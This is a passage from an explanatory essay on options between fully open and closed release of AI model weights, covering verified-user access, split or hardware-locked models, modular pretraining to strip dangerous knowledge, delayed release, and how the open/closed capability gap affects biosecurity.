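Several proposals fall between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Özcan and colleagues want release conditions to become stricter as models become more capable, and they want openness to depend on evidence of safety. For the most sensitive models, they suggest that only verified users might get the weights.

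Giving weights to verified users would let them study and retrain a model freely, but a single theft or leak could make the weights public. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping part of the model on their own servers, or by locking it to particular hardware. Casper and colleagues treat both methods as research problems. Splitting a model this way slows it down, and nobody knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the part kept on the server. Running a model in encrypted form is practical only up to tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has.

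A newer approach is to confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. The public would get the rest, and trusted users could get the whole model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) demonstrates a version of this, and Maiwald and colleagues note that the tests went up to 5 billion parameters. If the approach works at full size, it would suit biology very well, because the developer could give a vaccine laboratory the complete model without training a second one. It would still be vulnerable to anyone who can retrain the public part on the missing material.

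A simpler option is to delay publishing the weights. A developer can first offer the model on its own servers, watch what people do with it, and release the weights some months later if nothing goes badly wrong. The developer loses little by waiting and can still decide not to publish. Hosted use won't reveal everything, though, because people with bad intentions may prefer to wait until they can download the model.

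The benefit of delaying a release depends on what other developers have already published. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. Casper and colleagues use a figure of 6 to 12 months, based on work from 2024 and 2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind. A company whose model is level with them would gain very little safety by waiting, but waiting could make a large difference if its model were much stronger, because publishing the weights would close the gap immediately.

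The gap between closed and open models also limits how long careful vetting can keep a closed model's dangerous skills from the public. If open models catch up in eight months, that delay is more useful for fixing software than for preparing vaccines. For biology, it therefore matters a great deal whether developers test the next open models before release, as OpenAI did, and what they do if the results are bad.
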